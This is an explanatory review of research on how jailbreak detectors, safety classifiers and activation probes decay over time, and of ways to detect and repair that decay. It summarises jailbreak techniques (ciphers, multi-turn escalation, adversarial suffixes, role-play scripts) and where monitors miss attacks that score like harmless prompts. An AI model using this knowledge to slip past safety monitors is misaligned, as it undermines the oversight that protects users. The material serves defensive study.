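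The benign prompts came from WildChat, which also contains some jailbreaks. To find them, Piet and colleagues had the open model Mistral answer every prompt and ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the answers. They read the 1,200 prompts whose answers the tool flagged and found 54 jailbreaks. The final dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts.

### Nine months without retraining

Piet and colleagues trained the detector, a small open language model (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters), on the first month of data to classify prompts. They compared three policies for the other nine months: never retraining, retraining every week with human labels for every prompt, and retraining every week on the detector's own labels. Each week's version classified the next week's prompts before any later version trained on them.

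With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 2 of every 1,000 jailbreaks at first and 55 of every 1,000 in the last month. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole test period.

| Policy | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
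| Weekly retraining with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The version with human labels serves the same purpose as the same-period classifier in the comment study. It caught nearly all jailbreaks throughout, so the fixed detector got worse because its training data were old, not because jailbreaks had become harder to detect in general.

Piet and colleagues ran this comparison ten times with different random seeds. The fixed detector's results had a margin of ±2.0 percentage points, and the retrained detectors' margins were below 0.1. The 3.9-point gap at the 0.1% false positive rate therefore shows a clear benefit from retraining, but the 1.8-point gap at the 1% rate is within the margin. The stricter threshold also depends on only about 20 prompts (0.1% of 19,650).

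Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The fixed detector's confidence in them declined gradually over the nine months, so a detector retrained every week still labelled almost all the new jailbreaks correctly. This is the favourable case in self-training theory, where each shift in the data is small compared with the gap between the classes.

Repetition in the simulated data probably helped too. The 3,000 jailbreaks reuse 74 exploits (the sampling missed the other two) about 40 times each, changing only the harmful request. A detector that recognises an exploit's first few uses can learn to catch the rest by training on its own labels. Real users also copy popular jailbreaks word for word, but some edit them, which the simulation leaves out.

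### Where self-training failed

In three cases from the same experiments, a self-trained detector did worse than one that was never updated. The next table compares these cases with the main result, all at a 1% false positive rate.

| Setting | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, all data | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
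| Retraining on the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not reported |
| Frozen model with a retrained output layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

One week of human labels gave the first detector too little information about the starting traffic to label the following weeks reliably. A detector trained on that week and never retrained did as well at this threshold as one trained on a month, so the shortage of labels hurt performance through the retraining.

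To reduce computation, the detector was retrained on only the prompts it was least sure about, which were thought most likely to have changed. But it is also most likely to mislabel these prompts, and without the easy ones there are fewer correct labels to outweigh the errors. Choosing uncertain examples makes much more sense when a person will label them. Keeping a quarter of the data gave the same 97.8%, and keeping a tenth gave 96.8%.

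In the last case, Piet and colleagues froze the language model and retrained only a small classifier on top of it. This detector was the best of all when retrained on human labels but one of the worst when retrained on its own labels. They suggest that a small detector needs to update all its weights to keep up with drift. TinyLlama, a model about a third the size of the main one, updated all its weights, and self-training raised its catch rate from 93.5% to 94.6%. Human labels raised it to 99.7%, so self-training achieved less than a fifth of the gain from human labels.

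None of the three cases proves that self-training does harm, because each is a single run and the losses are between 0.2 and 0.8 points. A loss of 0.2 points is about eight jailbreaks, and the fixed detector's result in the main experiment varied by far more than that between random seeds. The one-week result reverses at a 0.3% false positive rate, where self-training caught 97.3% and the fixed detector 95.5%. The gap between self-training and human labels is much more convincing. It was over two points in the one-week case and over four with the frozen model, although it was zero in the main experiment.

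A company that skipped human labelling after the first month would need an audit sample to find out which of these cases it was in.

### Judging a jailbreak by its effects

Self-training can't be relied on to handle a jailbreak unlike any before it. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, *active monitoring*, which examines a prompt's effect on a model rather than its appearance. A reusable jailbreak should make a model comply with many different harmful requests, even if the jailbreak's wording changes.

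The system starts with prompts that have already produced a harmful response. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The system then attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the responses contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak. A prompt that works only for its original request usually fails this test, because the test model either refuses the new requests or keeps answering the old one.

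At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, a smaller share than the self-trained detector caught on the same dataset. Piet and colleagues also tested both on jailbreaks written by two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, neither of which appears in the training data. Active monitoring did better on these. It caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful responses, compared with 10% for the self-trained detector. For GCG, which often adds strings of apparent nonsense to a request, the figures were 79% and 14%.

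Active monitoring can't block the first successful use of a jailbreak, because it needs a harmful response before it can begin. It is better for finding new jailbreaks for analysts, who can add them to the detector's training data. Piet and colleagues also tried a combination without analysts, in which active monitoring checked everything the detector had passed. The catch rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The improvement in catch rate comes from a handful of prompts, since a detector that catches 99.8% of 3,900 jailbreaks misses about eight.

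Piet and colleagues report that active monitoring's accuracy did not drift over the ten months. The method still depends on a moderation tool to recognise harmful responses, and that tool is also a risk estimator. Active monitoring could therefore become stale too if the company changed its content rules or the language model began to give harmful answers in a new style.

### What the 2023 data leave out

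The speed of decay in JailbreaksOverTime depends partly on the simulation. If more than the assumed half of users had followed the newest trends, popular exploits would have replaced one another faster. Each exploit also enters the simulation only on the day its vote count peaked, so the data omit earlier use by a few people.

The benign and malicious prompts mostly come from different sources. WildChat contains ordinary conversations, and the jailbreaks are website posts joined to requests from research datasets. A detector may have learned to tell these sources apart as well as to recognise jailbreaks. It would then look more accurate than it would be on a single stream of live traffic, and its own labels would look more trustworthy.

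Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't change their prompts to get past it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to defeat the safety training of chatbots such as ChatGPT. A detector that attackers were testing their prompts against would probably go out of date faster than this one did. The data cover only reusable jailbreaks that work in a single message, so they can't show how detectors age against attacks spread over a long conversation or written for one request.

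The assumption that correct labels never change excludes decay caused by new content rules. In 2023, the most popular jailbreaks were long role-playing scripts that strangers copied from one another. The worsening from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months is good evidence that a fixed jailbreak detector can become stale within months, but a company could not apply that rate to its traffic in 2026.

### Seven years of Android malware

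Malware detection has longer records, and its attackers do try to avoid detection. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), a classifier judges an Android app from features such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contains. A classifier trained on a year of apps had an F1 score of 0.99, which fell to 0.76 after six months of newer apps. Without updates, a classifier missed an average of 38% of malware over seven years.

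Chen and colleagues tested ways of choosing a limited number of new apps for human labelling each month. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method reduced the average miss rate to 14%, and theirs reduced it to 9%. They then repeated the experiment on apps from 2019 to 2021. The next table shows how often their method missed malware. Its false positive rate was about 0.5% or less throughout.

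| Labels per month | Malware missed, July 2013 to December 2018 | Malware missed, July 2020 to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 21.5% |

In the newer data, four times as many labels brought no improvement, and even with 400 labels a month, more than a fifth of malware went undetected. The best earlier methods missed about a third with the same 400 labels. Regular retraining with human labels therefore does not always restore a classifier's original accuracy, although it did in JailbreaksOverTime, where humans labelled everything.

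The choice of which apps to label affected how well two classifiers recovered from Mecor, a ransomware family that spread in June 2014. Both Chen and colleagues' classifier and the best earlier one initially missed every Mecor sample. The earlier method chose apps whose scores were closest to the borderline and picked no Mecor apps, and its performance stayed low for the rest of the year. Chen and colleagues' method compares each app with the most similar ones in the training data and looks for conflicts between their labels and the classifier's prediction. It selected some Mecor samples in June, and its F1 score recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July.

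This problem of confident mistakes also affects audits based on uncertainty. A random sample would have been a reasonable safeguard. If June was a typical month for 2014, Mecor accounted for roughly 60 of nearly 5,000 apps, so a random 200 apps would have included two or three Mecor apps on average.

Chen and colleagues also found that continuing to train the existing neural network worked better than training a new one from scratch. A month's new labels can make up less than 1% of the training data, so they have little effect on a network trained from scratch. An existing network already handles the old examples well, so it learns mostly from the new ones. When 200 apps a month were selected using a simple neural network's uncertainty, this change alone reduced the network's miss rate from 19.7% to 15.9%.

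Self-training has a worse record with malware. Chen and colleagues mention DroidEvolver, a detector that updated itself with its own labels to avoid the cost of human ones. Later research found that training on these labels quickly poisoned the model. This may be because malware changes in larger steps than the jailbreaks of 2023 did, which would make the detector's own labels less reliable.

Even these results may overstate what retraining can achieve. Chen and colleagues had no human analysts, and took their labels from antivirus programs' later verdicts on the same apps. An analyst who saw a new kind of malware in its first week would make more mistakes. In the newer dataset, they also removed disputed cases by counting an app as malware only if more than 15 antivirus programs had flagged it, and as benign only if none had. *CITADEL* (2025), a system that also learns from unlabelled apps,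 reports better results than earlier methods on four Android datasets.

### Suicide-risk models and slower change

Estimators also go out of date when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), Xiong, Guo and colleagues studied models that predict from hospital records whether a patient with a mental health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year. The records covered 2005 to 2021 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. During that time the hospitals changed diagnosis coding systems and went through the COVID-19 pandemic.

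The study measures accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. To measure ageing, Xiong and colleagues compared an old model with a new one on the same year's patients:

*relative loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)*

A model trained on data from all the years up to its creation lost 5.1% of its advantage over guessing after two years and 12.1% after eight. At that rate, an initial AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.76 after eight years. Models trained on a single year's patients lost more than 17% of their advantage over the same eight years.

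Xiong and colleagues also propose a method called ADAPT, which builds a separate model for each past year. It considers mixtures of these models that still predict reasonably well for current patients, then chooses a final model that would do as well as possible if the future matched the worst of those mixtures. Without any retraining, an ADAPT model lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. A company could use something similar to make its estimators last longer, but ADAPT assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that unprecedented events would need other methods, and a new kind of jailbreak is such an event.

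A small relative loss doesn't mean that a model is good. Maximin, another method in the comparison, lost only 5.2% after eight years, less than ADAPT. But it had less performance to lose, because its average AUC when new was 0.730, compared with 0.815 for ADAPT.

The suicide-risk models aged far more slowly than the malware classifiers, although the two were measured differently, so the comparison is inexact. Patients don't alter their records to avoid a high score, and many risk factors, such as alcoholism and earlier self-harm, stay relevant for years. The slow decline is probably a better guide to estimators of risks such as self-harm among chatbot users than to jailbreak detectors.

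The hospitals also recorded the outcomes for most predictions, which a chatbot company can rarely do. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could keep the same AUC while its stated probabilities became much too high or too low. Xiong and colleagues also used 20 patients without an attempt for every patient with one, which removes the real prevalence from the data. The study therefore can't show how well calibrated an old model remains.

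### Whether to keep old training data

The studies disagree about whether old examples help. For suicide risk, models trained on all earlier years were more accurate and degraded more slowly than models trained on the latest year alone. *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian hate speech from 2013 to 2022, also found that training on all years gave steadier results. A model trained on a different dataset, covering 2020 to early 2023, did worse on the earlier years, but differences in how the two datasets were collected could explain part of the gap.

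*No Time Like the Present* reports that outdated comments in the training data can make a moderation classifier worse on new ones. One possible reason is that words change meaning. If a phrase was harmless in old comments and later became an insult, the classifier learns the wrong label for it from the old examples. A suicide-risk model has less of this problem, since a record of self-harm means much the same in 2020 as in 2010.

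A jailbreak detector has good reason to keep its old examples, because old jailbreaks are still jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues kept everything, and note that the training data grow every week, which could become expensive over several years. Continuing to train an existing network, as Chen and colleagues did, can give new examples more influence without deleting the old ones.

Changing language also makes it harder to choose a classifier. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models in two experiments on hate speech that changes over time, and the results did not match those of static benchmarks. A company that chooses a moderation model by its score on a fixed benchmark may therefore get one that performs poorly on newer language.

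### How often to retrain

With enough good labels, the retraining interval made little difference in JailbreaksOverTime. After a month of initial human labels, a detector retrained monthly on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month at a 0.1% false positive rate, the same as one retrained weekly. The interval mattered more after only one week of initial labels. At a 0.3% false positive rate, self-training then caught 97.3% with weekly updates, 95.6% with monthly updates and 95.5% with updates every two months, the last of which was no better than leaving the detector alone. Retraining on human labels caught 99.8%, 99.8% and 99.6% at the same intervals. Frequent updates are therefore most important for a detector that labels its own data, because traffic can change so much during a long gap that the detector no longer labels it correctly.

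A record from 2026 suggests that some threats to language models now call for updates within days. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation classifier at Sangfor, a security company whose staff used to handle three or four new threats a month by hand. Since April 2026 an automated system has done most of the work. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over, and each update took 16 to 24 hours. The threats included harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols, and subjects the classifier had never covered, such as help with gambling.

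Staff first confirm the new threat and supply at least 30 examples, so this system does not rely on the old classifier to label it. Language models then use those examples to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. The old classifier's mistakes on these help determine which ones to use for training.

Ming and colleagues report that the updated classifier outperformed fixed classifiers up to five times its size on six new threats, but only the updated classifier had trained on those threats. The comparison shows the value of an update once staff know about a threat. It doesn't measure how quickly the classifier would have decayed without updates. The count of 15 threats also includes only those that somebody noticed.

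## Experiments on drift alarms and automatic recalibration

Sangfor's system starts an update only after staff have confirmed a new threat. An alarm that detects drift in the classifier's scores without needing labels might alert them sooner. Leong tested such an alarm on four safety classifiers and then tried to correct for the drift automatically.

### An alarm on classifier scores

Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong fine-tuned on the same labelled prompts. They share an architecture, but Text-Moderation started from a model already trained for moderation. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of a new kind:

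- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts ending in a string of characters that an automated method had chosen to fool a classifier.

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes for every combination, this made 800 runs.

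The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, which serve as the reference. For any score *s*, let *F_ref(s)* be the share of reference prompts that score *s* or lower, and *F_new(s)* the same share among the latest prompts. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the two:

*D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|*

*D* is 0 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. To choose a threshold, Leong ran the alarm on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

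All 800 shifted streams eventually triggered the alarm. Leong counts a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a separate control stream of 500 harmless prompts triggered no alarm. By that standard, 694 runs (86.8%) succeeded. The other 106 failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the control stream. On average, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the shift with a window of 100 and 45.6 prompts after it with a window of 200.

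The alarm went off on 5.6% of the control streams, with rates from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates are per 500 prompts, so a service with 100,000 prompts a day could expect about 11 false alarms daily. The true rates may be higher, because the control prompts came from the same pool that Leong used to set the thresholds.

Leong's latest version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. Two fixed errors in the alarm code, and he repeated all 800 runs afterward. The detection rate moved only from 86.6% to 86.8%, so the main result didn't depend on the errors. However, a claimed advantage for a betting test disappeared. That test had used 500 reference scores, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm had used only 100. When both used the same 500, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm took 27.5 prompts on average and the betting test took 35.7. The study is one person's work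 and still needs independent replication.

### What triggers the alarm

The reference prompts are all harmless and the new ones are mostly harmful, so the experiment tests whether the alarm detects a change in the composition of traffic, not a loss of accuracy.

Suppose a perfect classifier scores every harmless prompt below 0.1 and every harmful one above 0.9, and all of the reference scores lie below 0.5. Once 30 of the latest 100 prompts are harmful, only 70% of the latest scores lie below 0.5, so *D* is 0.30. The threshold in one of Leong's tests was 0.292, so the alarm would go off at the 30th harmful prompt. It would go off this quickly because the classifier had scored every prompt correctly.

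The classifiers read only the first 1,000 characters of each long text, and in 200 of the 300 examples the harmful passage came later. The alarm still went off, so it was mostly responding to unfamiliar but harmless text.

A small extra test used 22 prompts containing strings that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored most of them as low as ordinary harmless prompts, and the alarm on its scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. This is when a company most needs a warning. The 40 runs reuse the same 22 prompts, so they can't give a reliable detection rate. But any alarm that uses only the scores has this weakness, because it can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when they score alike.

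The shifts were also far larger than most real ones, because harmful prompts went from almost none of the traffic to all of it. In a simulation with smaller shares, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from the normal score over time, reached 80% detection at a 4% share, after about 930 prompts. The jailbreak in the earlier example raised harmful prompts from 1% of traffic to 1.36%. Even if the classifier had recognised every harmful prompt, *D* would have risen by only about 0.004.

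Ordinary variety in harmless traffic, however, is enough to trigger the alarm. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing, and scored them with DeBERTa. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic instead lowered the share to 2.6%.

Live traffic would probably be harder still, since Leong had removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. His mixture also contained only 2% code instead of the planned 15%. CUSUM's false alarm rate on this mixture rose to 100% in one run but stayed near 6% in another, so its sensitivity to small shifts may not be usable in practice.

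### Recalibration that changes nothing

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to repair the conformal prediction sets by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. The next table shows *coverage*, the share of prompts whose set contains the correct label. The target is 90%.

| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, reweighted | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, reweighted |
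|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% |

Coverage fell for every classifier, and reweighting restored much of it only for DeBERTa. The speed of the alarm was a poor guide to the size of the problem. On the jailbreaks, the alarm took about 24 prompts for DeBERTa, 25 for Text-Moderation, 28 for ShieldGemma and 42 for Llama Guard. The slower the alarm, the lower the classifier's coverage. Four classifiers are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if low scores for harmful prompts both reduce coverage and delay the alarm.

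Reweighting failed because of how the system estimates the weights. A logistic model learns to tell old prompts from new ones by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent text. Each embedding has 768 numbers in the small classifiers and 3,584 or 4,096 in the large ones, but Leong had only a few hundred prompts of each kind. When each embedding has more numbers than there are prompts, a linear model can nearly always separate two groups, even if they were formed at random.

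For every classifier except DeBERTa, this gave all 300 old prompts the minimum weight, which Leong had set at 0.1, so the weighting had no effect. Because the weights were equal, the effective sample size was about 300, the maximum, which would normally be a good sign.

Some of the small gains in the table may also come from the formula itself. It gives the new prompt a weight of 1 and each of the 300 old prompts a weight of 0.1, for a total of 31. Reaching 90% of that total takes 279 old prompts, or 93% of them, so the threshold rises slightly whatever the new traffic looks like.

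Leong checked the explanation by randomly splitting harmless prompts from a single source into an "old" group of 300 and a "new" group of 200. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the logistic model classified 94% of its training prompts correctly, but its AUC on held-out prompts was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The model still pushed 30% of the weights to the floor. A company can run the same check before it trusts a set of weights. If the model separates only the prompts it trained on, it has found chance patterns. If it also separates held-out prompts perfectly, the old data probably contain too few prompts like the new traffic for any weights to help. Leong didn't run this check on the two large classifiers. DeBERTa passed it with the same number of dimensions as Text-Moderation, so dimension can't be the whole explanation.

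Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most made old and new prompts harder to separate, and the weights became usable again. Coverage on the jailbreaks rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard, from 55.5% to 88.5%, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, from 69.0% to 89.5%. ShieldGemma had already gained about 7.5 of those points with the useless weights. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 directions, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Llama Guard's effective sample size at 32 directions was only about 20, so its new threshold depended on very few old prompts.

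These gains are weak evidence that reweighting can handle a real shift. Every old prompt in the test was harmless and every new one counted as harmful, so the labels changed with the inputs. Reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones. The weights can raise the threshold, which puts more labels into each set and can send more prompts to reviewers. Leong did not measure the size of the sets, but DeBERTa's coverage of 98.5% on jailbreaks, well above its level before the shift, suggests that they grew more than necessary. He also tested the 32-direction repair on only one kind of shift.

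### Confidence as a warning sign

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested whether a stale classifier becomes less confident. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then left it unchanged and added artificial noise to the test embeddings to imitate an update of the language model.

The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, a drop of only 14%, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. When it reported 90% confidence, it was right 56% of the time. Its confidence fell so little because it depends only on a comment's distance from the decision boundary. Noise pushes scores in both directions, so many comments end up on the wrong side of the boundary but just as far from it as before.

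Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that causes the collapse as tiny, equivalent to turning each embedding by about 1°. Their formula implies something much larger. Each embedding has length 1 and 896 coordinates, and the formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of *σ* = 0.02 to every coordinate. The length of the noise is then about

*σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60*

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it rotates the embedding by about 31°, the angle whose tangent is 0.60. This is consistent with the signal-to-noise calculation in the paper's appendix, which multiplies 896 by 0.02² to get about 0.36, the square of 0.60.

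Another of the paper's formulas, which moves every embedding by 0.02 in the same fixed direction, does produce an angle of about 1°. This shift adds nearly the same amount to every score, so toxic comments should still rank above harmless ones and the AUC should hardly change. Sahoo and colleagues report that this kind of drift also led to a collapse at larger magnitudes, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

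Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes harmful text harder to detect in its embeddings. They compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference could equally come from size. Their experiment shows that a classifier can lose all its accuracy while remaining confident, so a company shouldn't rely on average confidence as an alarm. They didn't test a real model update, so the experiment can't show how often this happens, and they warn in the appendix that real updates may change embeddings differently.

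### Probes after real changes to a model

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, changed two open models in twelve ways and tested old probes on the results. Five changes were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and the other seven involved fine-tuning. Each probe was designed to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that the model should refuse.

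Quantisation made little difference. The median AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the method, and no probe became unusable. After fine-tuning, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% it ended below 0.70. Real updates can therefore make probes stale, but rarely as completely as the simulated noise did. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for personal information probes but only 8% for refusal probes. The 2,520 cases are not fully independent, since they combine the same few fine-tuned models with different layers and random seeds.

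New probes trained on the changed models regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The models still represented the same distinctions, but in a different direction from the one the old probes read. Duan therefore tried a repair without labels, which ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70.

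Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes across larger model changes. He trained them on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. He concludes that the probes remained usable within these families. But they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A company would find such a probe very hard to use at a fixed threshold, even if its AUC were respectable.

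### When the ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on a public model, then replaced the model with its successor while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. Some of the updates they tested turned a base model into a chat model, and others replaced one chat version with the next.

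In 18 tests, the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The next table shows four of the updates. Its second column gives the ratio of the new false positive rate to the old one, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two average rates.

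| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat models | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

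The last row is the most worrying for safety. The probe went from missing 26% of harmful prompts to missing 63%, while false alarms almost disappeared. Users would have had less to complain about, and a company that tracked only AUC would have concluded that the probe was fine.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of nine tests, which mostly covered updates from a base model to a chat model. The other two came from the second group, which mostly covered updates between chat models. The second group also used different input formats and more data, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the type of update.

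They compared several ways of noticing the problem without new labels. The best of them uses a stored set of harmless prompts. The company scores these with the old and new models and calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores each time. If *T* is the threshold, the estimated change in the false positive rate is

*Q((T − μ_new) / σ_new) / Q((T − μ_old) / σ_old)*

where *Q(z)* is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The check raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation and widens the spread by 20%. The threshold is then only (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2, or about 1.5 standard deviations above the new mean, and the estimated false positive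 rate is 6.4%.

Across all the layers Shire and Kim examined, this check caught 92% of the cases in the first group where the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same stored prompts caught more than the best check, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half of the harmless cases.

To repair the threshold, the company scores the stored harmless prompts with the new model and moves the threshold to the level that 1% of them exceed. In the first group of nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The repair needs no new labels because updating the model doesn't change whether a stored prompt is harmless.

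Mapping the new activations back to the old ones was much less reliable for this purpose. Shire and Kim tried two versions of Duan's repair, and both preserved the AUC. But in the first group, one version left the false positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests, and the other did so in six. A company that repairs a probe this way therefore still has to reset the threshold afterwards.

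Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold on harmless prompts restored the false positive rate only when those prompts came from the population for which the developers had validated the threshold. If a company's users have changed since it stored its prompts, it should replace the stored prompts with harmless ones from a current audit sample.

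## Experiments on learning new threats and on what updates break

When a classifier scores a new jailbreak like a harmless prompt, it has to learn the jailbreak from examples, because resetting the threshold doesn't help. At first the company may have only one or two examples. In experiments since 2024, a few have often been enough. But retraining on them can make the classifier worse at detecting older threats or cause it to misclassify some prompts it used to get right, and the new examples may be corrupt.

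### Learning an attack from one example

Attackers have publicly broken some new defences within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that developers focus on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can beat. They tested the idea on six kinds of attack, including requests written in a cipher and conversations that lead up to a harmful request gradually. The filter, Llama Guard 2, read each prompt before it reached one of three language models.

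The update starts from one successful attack of each kind. For each one, a second language model summarises how the attack works and writes about 1,000 variants that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. The filter then trains on roughly 5,000 to 6,000 variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. Finally, the researchers reset the filter's threshold so that the system refuses as many of the harmless training prompts as it did before the update.

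After the update, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also altered each attack, for example by switching to a different cipher, and the success rate of the altered attacks fell by a factor of more than 15. If 240 of every 1,000 attempts of each type had succeeded before the update, at most one would succeed afterwards with attacks of the same kinds and at most 16 with altered ones.

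Much of the filter's improvement came from the synthetic variants. When the filter was trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting familiar and altered attacks together. With 1,000 variants of each attack, about 1.3% did. Using a much larger model to write the variants reduced the success rate by about 40%, though the rate didn't fall steadily as model size increased. Some variants were useless, such as a supposed cipher attack that decoded to a muddled question about secure network access.

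A simpler defence used text patterns that a language model wrote to match the attacks. It also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but it did much worse on altered ones. That makes it a reasonable stopgap while a company retrains its filter.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. This result may be too favourable, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so the update also taught it what harmless WildChat prompts look like. Moderation tools had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, which probably left few borderline prompts of the kind a toxicologist might send.

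The experiment used a language model to judge which responses were harmful. It assumes that the company can recognise a harmful response after the user has received it. At least one attack of each kind therefore has to succeed before the filter can learn from it. Peng and colleagues warn that this may be inadequate where a single harmful response could cause serious damage, and that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to design attacks around them.

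### Treating unfamiliar prompts as possible attacks

A company could find its first examples sooner if its filter detected prompts unlike anything in its training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built such a filter with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. To show the need for it, they tested Llama Guard, which caught 72% of a set of harmful requests in plain English, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they disguised the same requests in three different ways.

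AdaptiveGuard is a small language model, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which its developers trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. To measure how unfamiliar a prompt is, it takes the list of numbers *f(x)* that the model uses to represent the prompt and calculates its *Mahalanobis distance* from each class:

*d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]*

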